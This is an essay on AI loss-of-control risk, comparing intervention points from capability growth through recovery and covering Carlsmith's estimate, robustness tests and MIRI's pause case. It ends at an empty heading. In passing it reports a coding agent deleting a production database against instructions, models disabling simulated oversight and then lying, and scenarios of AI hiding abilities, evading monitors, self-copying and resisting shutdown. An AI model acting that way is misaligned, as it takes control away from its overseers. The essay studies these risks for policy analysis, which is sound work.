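# Where to intervene between AI capability and loss of control

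## The path from capability to loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose actions matter. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised versions of this concern in the early decades of computing. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, point out that it has since entered law and policy. California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the critical incidents that developers of the most advanced models should report, and a European Union code of practice classes it as a systemic risk.

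Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of specialists, some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Most accounts of how people could lose control of AI share one causal chain. AI systems become more capable, more capable systems gain more power, and people lose control of systems powerful enough to do catastrophic harm. Much of the dispute over AI safety policy is about where to break this chain. An intervention point is a place in the chain where action can make the next step less likely.

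### Capability, power and alignment

Capability is what an AI system can do when it has the tools and access that a task needs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Capability, access, resources and authority all contribute to power. Stix and colleagues further distinguish affordances, the tools and resources a system can reach, from permissions, the actions it is authorised to take with them. For example, an email account is an affordance, and authorisation to send messages without a person's approval is a permission.

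A model that can find flaws in banking software better than any human specialist is very capable, but it has almost no power if it runs on an isolated machine where it can only answer one researcher's typed questions. It still has some power because the researcher reads the answers and may act on them. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances and permissions. Researchers disagree about how much power a model could gain through persuasion alone. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

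A simple trading program is the opposite case. A few lines of code that sell shares when prices fall can't hold a conversation or plan anything, but if they are connected to an exchange and an account worth billions, they can move a market within seconds. Many observers think automated high-frequency trading played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse of American share prices. Regulators afterwards introduced circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices cross a preset limit. These limited what the programs could do to the market without changing the programs' capabilities.

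Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most research has the narrower aim of making AI behave as intended, because scientists still don't know what coherent goals today's systems have, if any. This matters for anyone who relies on alignment as a safeguard, because good behaviour in tests is evidence about behaviour in similar conditions and may not carry over to different ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now regularly recognise when they are under test.

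Operators can also lose control of a system that is aligned. For example, a system might run a national electricity grid exactly as its operators wish, but the grid might depend on it so heavily that, although they could still direct it, nobody could switch it off without causing a national blackout. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), some writers treat losing control as a harm in itself, which would mean the operators have already been harmed, while most treat it as a hazardous state that may lead to harm. Even on the second view, the operators have a problem, because their intentions may change or the system may break down for reasons unrelated to its goals. Stix and colleagues call such a breakdown a "pure malfunction" and expect that it would still happen occasionally even if alignment were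 solved.

Misuse is also a separate problem, in which someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. The system may follow that person's instructions perfectly.

### The two-arrow diagram

Narayanan and Kapoor diagram the path as two arrows, one from rising capability to power and one from power to loss of control. People who hold what Narayanan and Kapoor call the superintelligence view expect AI to far exceed human ability and gain power whatever limits people set, so they would cut the second arrow by aligning the systems' goals. Narayanan and Kapoor hold the normal-technology view. They expect AI to spread, and societies to govern it, much as happened with earlier general-purpose technologies, and they would cut the first arrow by limiting what AI systems can reach and do.

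The other camp's reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues against six theses from the essay, including the thesis that control without alignment is enough. But the two camps overlap more than the diagram suggests. Stix and colleagues expect highly advanced AI and take misalignment seriously, yet most of the measures they recommend for today limit deployment, affordances and permissions. They focus on these limits because researchers haven't agreed which capabilities or behavioural tendencies could cause a loss of control, or at what level, whereas an organisation can already decide which accounts an AI agent may use.

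A different breakdown, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, helps to show what each arrow contains. It names three factors that would have to be present together:

- capabilities sufficient to undermine human control;
- a propensity to use them harmfully;
- a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity.

Access and opportunity turn capability into power, and a harmful propensity turns power into a loss of control. If each of these is necessary, removing any one is enough to prevent a loss of control. But a harmful propensity may not be necessary. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, all the access and capability they need to cause a loss of control, and only a catalyst is missing. That catalyst could be misalignment or a pure malfunction. On their account, preventing power from leading to a loss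 of control requires ordinary engineering reliability as well as alignment.

The diagram leaves out two things. The first is the growth of capability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, so they take that growth as given and look only for later places to intervene. If governments or companies could slow the growth, they could intervene earlier.

The other is what happens after control fails. The diagram ends at loss of control, but the essay's main approach to catastrophic risk is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover while keeping its essential functions. Recovery also depends on what happened before control failed. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* cautions that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the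 problem. Limits on AI systems' power may therefore affect whether people can end an accident, even when those limits fail to prevent it.

### Does a loss of control have to be permanent?

Definitions of loss of control differ most on how difficult it must be to regain control. The 2025 International AI Safety Report required that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues objected that this left it unclear whether a very difficult but possible recovery would count. The 2026 edition settles this by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The Singapore Consensus of August 2026 keeps the older wording.

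The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a lower threshold. It refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not mention whether they can regain that ability. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released the Code in July 2025 as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU AI Act. Its wording therefore shapes what companies look for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) also does not require the loss of control to be permanent. It describes models that diverge from authorised constraints until a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes.

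These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same incident. A coding agent wiped a company's entire production database after its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. Read literally, the EU definition counts this as loss of control because the user could not reliably direct the system. The International AI Safety Report's definition does not, because the agent was easy to stop. Stix and colleagues argue against the literal reading because the Code lists loss of control as a systemic risk. Systemic risks must significantly affect the EU market, so deleting one company's database would not qualify.

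Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start further back, with the complaint that the literature rarely explains what control is before discussing its loss. On their definition, to be in control is to be able to choose goals that are within reach but would not come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. Whoever is in control, whether a person, a firm or humanity as a whole, needs four things:

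- the ability to set goals and to revise them;
- a working control loop, which means sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening;
- "requisite variety", or enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way;
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts and the goals of the whole.

Whether someone has lost control in this sense depends on whose control is meant and at what level. The owner of the wiped database lost control of one project, perhaps without losing control of the business. It also follows that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If faulty software blocks a city's food deliveries, the residents can no longer reliably feed themselves, even though the software hasn't taken control of anything.

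This usefully corrects the two-arrow diagram, in which AI systems always acquire power before anyone loses control. But the definition is broad. The authors say the potential for such losses has existed for a long time and at levels of AI far below superintelligence, so the definition alone can't identify the cases that call for exceptional measures.

Defining loss of control as permanent rules out recovery by definition, which is awkward when comparing intervention points. The 2026 wording avoids this by including cases where regaining control is possible but very costly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole framework on the distinction between extremely costly and impossible recovery. It adds that even an irrecoverable loss need not mean extinction, since people might survive in a permanently marginal position.

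### Active and passive loss

In active loss of control, AI systems undermine people's ability to control them, for example by concealing their actions, disabling monitoring or copying themselves elsewhere. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, perhaps because they trust the systems too much or depend on them too heavily to intervene. The loss-of-control chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only the active kind, while the Singapore Consensus includes both.

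Some laboratory evidence shows models behaving in ways that could contribute to active loss of control. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Because such an instruction encourages this behaviour, the result is better evidence of what models can do than of what they tend to do unprompted. The February 2026 report judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable a loss of control. The Singapore Consensus repeated that judgement in August, citing the report.

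Passive loss can happen without such behaviour. People hand over decisions one at a time, each for a sensible reason, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment. Alignment gives weak protection against this and might even speed it up, since users will gladly rely on a system that reliably does what they want. Limits on permissions help only as long as people want to keep them.

The Singapore Consensus also raises the possibility that people may deliberately release highly autonomous agents, a case that fits neither description well. It cites two existing projects, Conway and Moltbook, as evidence that agents can already act with considerable autonomy, even earning cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation.

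Loss of control can be fast or slow, whether it is active or passive. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a decisive loss, an overt and quick takeover, from an accumulative one, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until some event triggers the failure. A slow loss may have no identifiable moment when control was gone, which is a problem for any plan that depends on sounding an alarm.

### Apollo Research's three degrees

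Stix and colleagues approached the problem of definition by asking what kinds of events researchers describe when they write about loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four leading definitions. Only 12 contained enough detail to estimate economic damage, and the team placed these on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to prevent further damaging actions by the AI system and to halt the damage already under way. The team used these placements to derive three degrees of loss of control.

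| Degree | What it covers | Position on the scale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion in damage | A coding agent wipes a database against instructions |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | Between $1.4 billion and existential catastrophe | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and recovery is slow |
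| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | Existential catastrophe | Human extinction |

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. None were deviations, so the paper reserves the term "loss of control" for the bounded and strict degrees. It adds that some deviations may still be early warnings of something worse.

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion (about $1.4 billion after adjusting for inflation). The same assessment set the threshold at $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. A $500 million accident would therefore be a deviation under the first threshold but a national-level event under the second. The choice of threshold made no difference to the 12 scenarios, the smallest of which involved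 about $30 billion in damage, but it could matter a good deal for real incidents.

The chart has a more basic weakness. Stix and colleagues lacked separate data on persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both axes. As a result, the chart effectively has one axis and can't be used to distinguish a brief disaster from a moderate harm that nobody can stop. The distinction matters because the two call for different remedies. Limits on an AI system's power reduce how much damage it can do, while emergency plans and means of shutdown reduce how long the damage lasts. The sample is also skewed. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to price, and they left out human disempowerment because its nature is so uncertain. That omission removes much of what other writers mean by passive loss.

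The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades the condition of the controls. At level 5 of its scale, the control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised, corrective measures don't work and few options for containment remain. A scale like this is probably more useful to an operator during an incident than one based on losses, because the operator can check whether a shutdown command works long before anyone can add up the losses.

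### The intervention points in causal order

The chain has four intervention points: the two arrows, capability growth, and recovery. They differ in tractability, meaning how much of the risk a given amount of added effort removes. Market incentives and defensive uses of AI each affect more than one point. Incentives influence how fast companies develop AI and how much access they give it. Defensive uses can shift the offence-defence balance, which is whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, and can speed up detection and repair.

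1. **The growth and spread of capability.** Governments and developers can slow the development of more capable systems, or practise nonproliferation, which means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, make nonproliferation harder. The Singapore Consensus puts them between 3 and 12 months behind the leading closed models.
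2. **The step from capability to power.** Developers and the organisations that deploy AI can decide where to use it, which affordances to provide and which permissions to grant. The standard rule in computer security is least privilege, under which a user or program gets only the access its task requires.
3. **The step from power to loss of control.** Developers can align systems that hold power, and engineers can make malfunctions rarer and less dangerous.
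4. **The period after control has failed.** Operators and governments can detect the failure, contain the systems involved and restore human control, while wider resilience keeps essential services running in the meantime.

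## How to judge whether an intervention point is tractable

The tractability of an intervention point is a ratio:

tractability = risk removed ÷ effort added

Effort can mean money, researchers' time or political capital, as long as the same unit is used for every point being compared. The effort measured has to be *added* effort because a government with a million dollars to spend needs to know what that million would achieve, which can differ greatly from the average effect of past spending.

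The term comes from a method for choosing between charitable causes. EA Forum's *ITN framework* traces the method to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at a charity-research project that later became the foundation Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, which the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours presented. It multiplies three quantities:

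- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved;
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources;
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar.

The units cancel, which leaves the good done per extra person or dollar.

Importance doesn't help in choosing between points on the same chain, because intervening at any of them serves to prevent the same catastrophe. This fits the observation in *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* that effective altruists mostly choose between broad causes by importance, while their disagreements about strategy within a cause tend to depend on tractability.

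Neglectedness still matters. If the world spends $1 billion a year at one intervention point and $10 million at another, an extra $1 million is a 0.1% increase at the first and a 10% increase at the second. Cotton-Barratt defines tractability as the return per percentage increase in spending, so this difference is counted under neglectedness. Risk removed per dollar already includes it. Neglect is a reason to expect more from an extra dollar, but a field may be empty because nobody has found anything useful to do there.

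*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability rarely differs by more than a hundredfold between problems if returns are roughly logarithmic, that is, if each doubling of resources solves about the same further share of a problem. Anyone who claims a larger gap must think that one problem is unusually tractable, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that the other problem has no feasible plan of attack. People who hold the superintelligence view are in effect claiming that there is no feasible plan for limiting power, which may be right but needs a separate argument.

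A politically difficult intervention can be more tractable than an easy one. Suppose a treaty would halve the risk but has only a 4% chance of adoption, while a reporting rule is certain to pass and would cut the risk by 1%. The treaty campaign has an expected cut of 2%, so at equal cost it is twice as tractable, even though it will almost certainly fail. The same arithmetic applies when the technical outcome is uncertain. A research programme with a one-in-ten chance of cutting the risk by 80% has an expected cut of 8%, which is more than the 5% from a well-understood fix that is sure to work.

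### The chain as a product

The path from capability to loss of control can be written as a product of probabilities:

P(loss of control) = P(capable systems) × P(power, given capability) × P(loss of control, given power)

"Given" means that each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. For illustration only, let the capability factor be 0.9, the power factor 0.5 and the control factor 0.2. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09, or 9%.

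Halving any one factor halves the total, from 0.09 to 0.045, so the largest factor isn't necessarily the best target. The choice depends on how much it would cost to halve each one. Suppose the same budget could cut the power factor by 20%, from 0.5 to 0.4, or the control factor by 40%, from 0.2 to 0.12. Cutting the power factor would lower the total to 0.072, while cutting the control factor would lower it to 0.054 and so remove twice as much risk.

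Proportional cuts are easy to confuse with cuts in percentage points. Taking ten points off the capability factor lowers the total only to 0.08, while taking ten points off the control factor lowers it to 0.045. But these cuts are hardly comparable, because ten points is half of the control factor and only a ninth of the capability factor.

The ranking can also change as spending grows. The first limits on an AI agent's permissions may have almost no drawbacks, while later ones block useful work. Planners therefore need to compare the next step at each intervention point, and may end up funding work at several of them.

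To account for recovery, the calculation needs a fourth factor: the probability that a loss of control ends in lasting catastrophe. If that were 0.5, the chance of catastrophe in the example would be 0.045. Better shutdown and repair would lower that chance, just as reducing any other factor would. Resilience also reduces the harm from accidents well short of catastrophe, which this calculation does not include.

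Interventions rarely change only one factor. Suppose better alignment halves the control factor to 0.1, and operators respond by trusting AI systems with much more access, which raises the power factor from 0.5 to 0.8. The total then falls only to 0.072, instead of the 0.045 it would have reached if the power factor had stayed at 0.5. Limits on power can also lower the control factor. If operators withhold access from the least reliable systems first, the systems that do gain power will be safer on average.

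### When barriers fail together

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Two barriers that each fail 10% of the time will fail together only 1% of the time if their failures are independent. If the failures are correlated, the probability is higher. For two barriers with the same failure rate *p* and a correlation of *ρ* between their failures, it is:

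P(both fail) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.1 and *ρ* at 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Adding the second barrier cuts the risk from 10% to 5.5%, not to the 1% we would get if the barriers failed independently, because once one barrier has failed, the other fails 55% of the time.

Reducing the correlation between barrier failures is therefore worthwhile in itself. Halving the failure rate of one barrier, with the correlation still at 0.5, lowers the joint failure rate from 5.5% to about 3.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.2, with both failure rates unchanged, lowers it to 2.8%. If the two improvements take the same effort, making the barriers fail for different reasons reduces the risk of joint failure more.

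In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor count defence in depth among the advantages that defenders have over deceptive AI systems. They expect existing institutions, from financial controls to safety regulation, to supply many of the layers. They also describe how, when many applications rely on one AI model, attackers can exploit a flaw in that model across all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Safeguards can share flaws in the same way. For example, a monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches may miss the agent's mistakes.

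Safeguards are more likely to fail together when an intelligent opponent is trying to defeat them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts power-seeking AI agents with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Such agents would work against attempts to stop them, so they might look for weaknesses in every layer of safeguards at once. He also describes how one failure could set off others. Misaligned systems might behave well long after deployment because trying to gain power would risk detection and correction, then make the attempt once other misaligned systems had disrupted society. If so, years of good behaviour from many separate systems would be weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

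### Carlsmith's estimate

Joseph Carlsmith's report, written while he was at Open Philanthropy, is a well-known attempt to assign probabilities to a chain of this kind. He asked how likely AI systems were to permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and broke the question into six premises. Each probability in the table assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
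|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks conferring power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
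| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and collectively cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith concluded that the probability was about 5%, and in May 2022 he added a note raising it to above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had come to think more likely.

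He gave reasons for each number. For example, he put the third premise at only 40% partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, unless systems deceived their testers. He was less hopeful about the fourth because he expected less responsible developers to use risky systems and pressure everyone else to follow. For the fifth, he allowed that the world might still act in time after suffering a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

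Carlsmith acknowledged that his figures were unstable. When he entered low and high estimates for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also warned that forecasters may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true when estimating later ones, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. People also hesitate to assign very high probabilities, so adding premises tends to lower the answer. To check for this, he wrote a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He doubted that this check did much, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

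The product is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith thought such cases might add a percentage point or two.

In his chain, faulty objectives come first and are the reason systems seek power, which is a different order from the two-arrow diagram. Under his third premise, whether a system would seek power in practice also depends on its capabilities and circumstances, including physical constraints and monitoring. On this account, alignment reduces the chance that systems gain power, and limits on access reduce the chance that flawed objectives matter. Each remedy can therefore act on both arrows, although the diagram assigns it only one.

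Halving the probability of any one premise would halve Carlsmith's 5% estimate, but knowing this isn't enough to judge tractability. Carlsmith explicitly set aside the question of which interventions were available, and his report contains no costs.

### The objection to risk probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor reject such numbers as a basis for public policy, and made the full case in an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact, though nobody has seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and have a physical model for extrapolating to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor find no useful reference class and no reliable model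 for human extinction caused by AI. They conclude that forecasters have only their own judgement to rely on, and call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Forecasts of the risk of extinction from AI diverge widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another about extinction risks, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among the superforecasters, the median was 0.38%, and a quarter gave figures close to zero.

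Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' track records can't settle who is right, because scoring rules barely penalize overestimating the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Reliably establishing that this forecaster is worse would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

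Further debate has not obviously helped. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the same institute, FRI, brought sceptics and concerned forecasters together for eight weeks. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%.

*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) is one attempt to supply the missing reference classes. It combines several of them in different ways to get starting estimates of the probability that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) causes extinction by 2070. These range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas Groff concludes that reference classes offer a non-speculative case for concern, though most don't support a probability of doom above 50%. His estimates for AI control over current human resources, which is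 closer to loss of control than extinction is, are much higher, between 5% and 60%. His work weakens the claim that no reference class is available. But the highest extinction estimate is more than 1,600 times the lowest, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's other complaint, that the analyst's choice of class decides the answer.

This objection applies less to comparing intervention points than to estimating the total risk. In the worked example, spending on the control factor removed twice as much risk as spending on the power factor. That would still be true if the total were 0.0009 instead of 0.09, because the shared factors cancel. Someone can therefore be very uncertain about the size of the risk and still have good reason to prefer one intervention point.

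The estimate of how much a given budget would cut each factor doesn't cancel, and the evidence for it is uneven. Security teams can study how much damage intruders do under tight and loose access controls, so an estimate for limits on permissions can draw on ordinary experience. Nobody has comparable records for the effect of alignment research on systems far more capable than today's. This is a reason to put wider error bars on the estimate for alignment, but not to assume that its effect is small.

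A reader's comment below the essay points out that AI has no baseline in which nobody intervenes, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of product development. An asteroid does have such a baseline, since its natural path does not depend on human activity. The commenter goes too far in concluding that this difference makes the probabilistic approach useless, since tractability requires only a comparison with what companies and governments would do anyway. But estimates such as Carlsmith's already include some expected response to early accidents, so an analyst who credits a new policy with producing that response will count it twice.

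### Policies that help on either view

Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments judge policies by robustness instead of probabilities, preferring those that remain helpful, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Their reasons are political as well as practical. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

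In their earlier essay, they worded the test as whether a policy helps on balance "even if the risk is negligible". Another commenter asked whether policies should also have to help if the risk is high. The test in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is fairer because it covers both low and high risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience using a scheme from Marchant and Stevens, who contrast resilience with risk analysis, precaution and liability. Risk analysis and precaution require regulators to identify dangers before deployment, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is rarely possible with AI. Liability applies after harm occurs, but causes can be hard to prove and the threat of lawsuits may deter useful development. Resilience combines preparing for harm with recovering from it, and Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups.

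| Group | Examples | If AI is normal technology | If superintelligence is coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society generally | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Helps | Helps |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical expertise in government, international cooperation | Helps | Helps |
| Direct safeguards | Early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, incentives for defenders to adopt AI | Helps | Helps |
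| Spreading AI and authority over it | Open model releases, more competition, AI widely available for defence, several regulators instead of one | Helps | May make AI harder to control |

The disagreement over the fourth group comes from different assumptions about how many failures it takes to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about people and companies that use AI for their own ends, and about dependence on a few suppliers. In their view, if one model among many fails, the damage is limited and defenders with good models can respond, whereas nonproliferation would create single points of failure.

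Suppose instead that a single escaped system could overpower everyone. Each additional developer then adds to the risk. If each has a 2% chance of losing control of such a system, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with five developers and 64% with fifty. Independence, which protects people when every barrier has to fail before anyone is harmed, raises the risk here because one failure is enough. Adding regulators could have either effect, since they might catch one another's mistakes, or a developer might move to the most lenient one.

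Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously and being ready to change course. How reasonable this advice is depends on whether changing course is possible. A government can merge its regulators or end a subsidy, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

### Combining the two criteria

A government can use the robustness test to rule out some policies, but not to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on whistleblower protection or an early warning system. Tractability estimates would let it rank those options, but the estimates may differ completely depending on whether it views AI as normal technology or expects superintelligence. For example, limits on permissions might halve the power factor if AI is normal technology, but barely change it if superintelligent systems can acquire access for themselves.

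In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing their position with that of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, can produce an inconsistent view, because the two make different assumptions about how technology affects society. They think common ground on policy matters more than agreement in beliefs. This suggests estimating tractability twice, once with each set of assumptions, and comparing the results for each policy, since averaging the assumptions would hide the differences.

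In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 1% if AI is normal technology and 20% if superintelligence is coming. A transparency rule reduces the risk by a twentieth in either case. A programme of open releases reduces the risk by a fifth in the normal case but increases it by a tenth in the other. Only the transparency rule passes the robustness test. Open releases lower expected risk only if the chance of superintelligence is below about 9%, and they lower it more than the transparency rule does only if that chance is below about 5%.

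Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this chance has no foundation either. They could also object that the example counts only catastrophes, when they are more concerned about inequality and concentrated power, which open releases might reduce. Including those harms would raise both thresholds. Still, the calculation requires only a judgement about whether the probability is above or below a threshold. Refusing to make any such judgement has a drawback too, because a strict rule against policies that are harmful on any view would rule out a useful policy that is harmful only on a very implausible one.

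The criteria therefore work best in sequence. A government can first rule out policies that would do serious and irreversible harm if a view it can't confidently dismiss turned out to be right, then rank the rest by how much risk they remove per unit of effort. Reversible policies from the fourth group can stay in the ranking, provided someone has decided in advance what evidence would justify ending them.

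That last condition makes measurement valuable, even though measuring AI does not directly lower any factor in the chain. Narayanan and Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, and plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform the real world. Readings from such a system would not show which view is correct, because Narayanan and Kapoor regard these capabilities as necessary but not always sufficient for large effects. But a government could use the readings to judge when to reconsider a decision about open releases, before the next model is available for anyone to download.

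## Slowing or limiting the growth of AI capability

Governments and companies can intervene before AI systems gain power by stopping the development of more capable models, pacing it so that safety work keeps up, or restricting who gets the resulting models. A worldwide stop would cap the capability of AI models everywhere. Pacing changes only when models reach a given level of capability. Restriction reduces the number of people and organisations that have the most capable models, without changing how capable models become or when.

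Even people in the industry confuse slowing capability growth with restricting access. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed a call for pacing in September 2026, then added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model restricts access, which may keep it away from criminals but does nothing about a system that escapes its developer's control before release.

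If the risk is the product of a capability factor, a power factor and a control factor, permanently stopping capability growth lowers the capability factor. Slowing growth only delays the rise in that factor, so it reduces the risk only if people use the extra time to make systems safer or society more resilient. The timing of the delay also matters. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares working on their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The drawback of waiting for more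 informative models is that they are informative because they already have some of the dangerous abilities.

### If every later barrier fails

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on alignment for two decades, wants AI development to stop. Its paper *The Problem* argues that every later barrier would fail against artificial superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including scientific and military ones).

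MIRI doesn't expect limits on an AI's power to hold. A superintelligent system buried underground without a network connection or human contact could do no harm, but it would also be useless. People build AI to change the world, so they give it the access it needs to do that.

MIRI also does not expect alignment to work in time. Developers shape a model by rewarding behaviour they can observe, and they have no method for installing a particular goal or checking that it is there. MIRI expects the resulting system to pursue a proxy for the intended goal, much as people evolved to like sweet and fatty food because it once indicated good nutrition. Tests would reveal little, because a system may behave well until it has a real chance of taking over. The first real test of an alignment method would therefore come when its failure could be catastrophic.

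On this account, detection and recovery are no more likely to work. A system pursuing almost any long-term goal would have reason to prevent people from switching it off. A superintelligent one could hide its abilities until it was ready and then try several routes to power at once, and only one would have to succeed. If one developer noticed the danger and stopped, less careful ones could continue. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively soon.

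If the power and control factors stay close to 1 whatever anyone does, only reducing the capability factor can lower the risk. But MIRI's conclusion holds only if every later barrier fails against systems far more capable than any that exist. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the premise about access. They argue in their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay that organisations will hand consequential decisions only to systems that have already proved reliable in less critical work. MIRI thinks good behaviour when the stakes are low doesn't predict good behaviour when they are high, while Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can find and fix.

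MIRI's most immediate request, short of a ban, is that governments create an "off switch", the systems needed to shut down frontier AI projects (those working on the most capable models) if they decide to. Governments would have to identify the developers, track the relevant hardware, confine advanced work to a few monitored sites, and settle who can order a shutdown. MIRI suggests that the switch would also help in smaller emergencies, such as bots spreading misinformation during an epidemic. It says oversight by the United States and a few allies would not be enough. Building the switch would cost much less than using it, so people who doubt MIRI's forecast could still support building it. However, a government able to close any AI project could abuse that power.

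### What each lever needs

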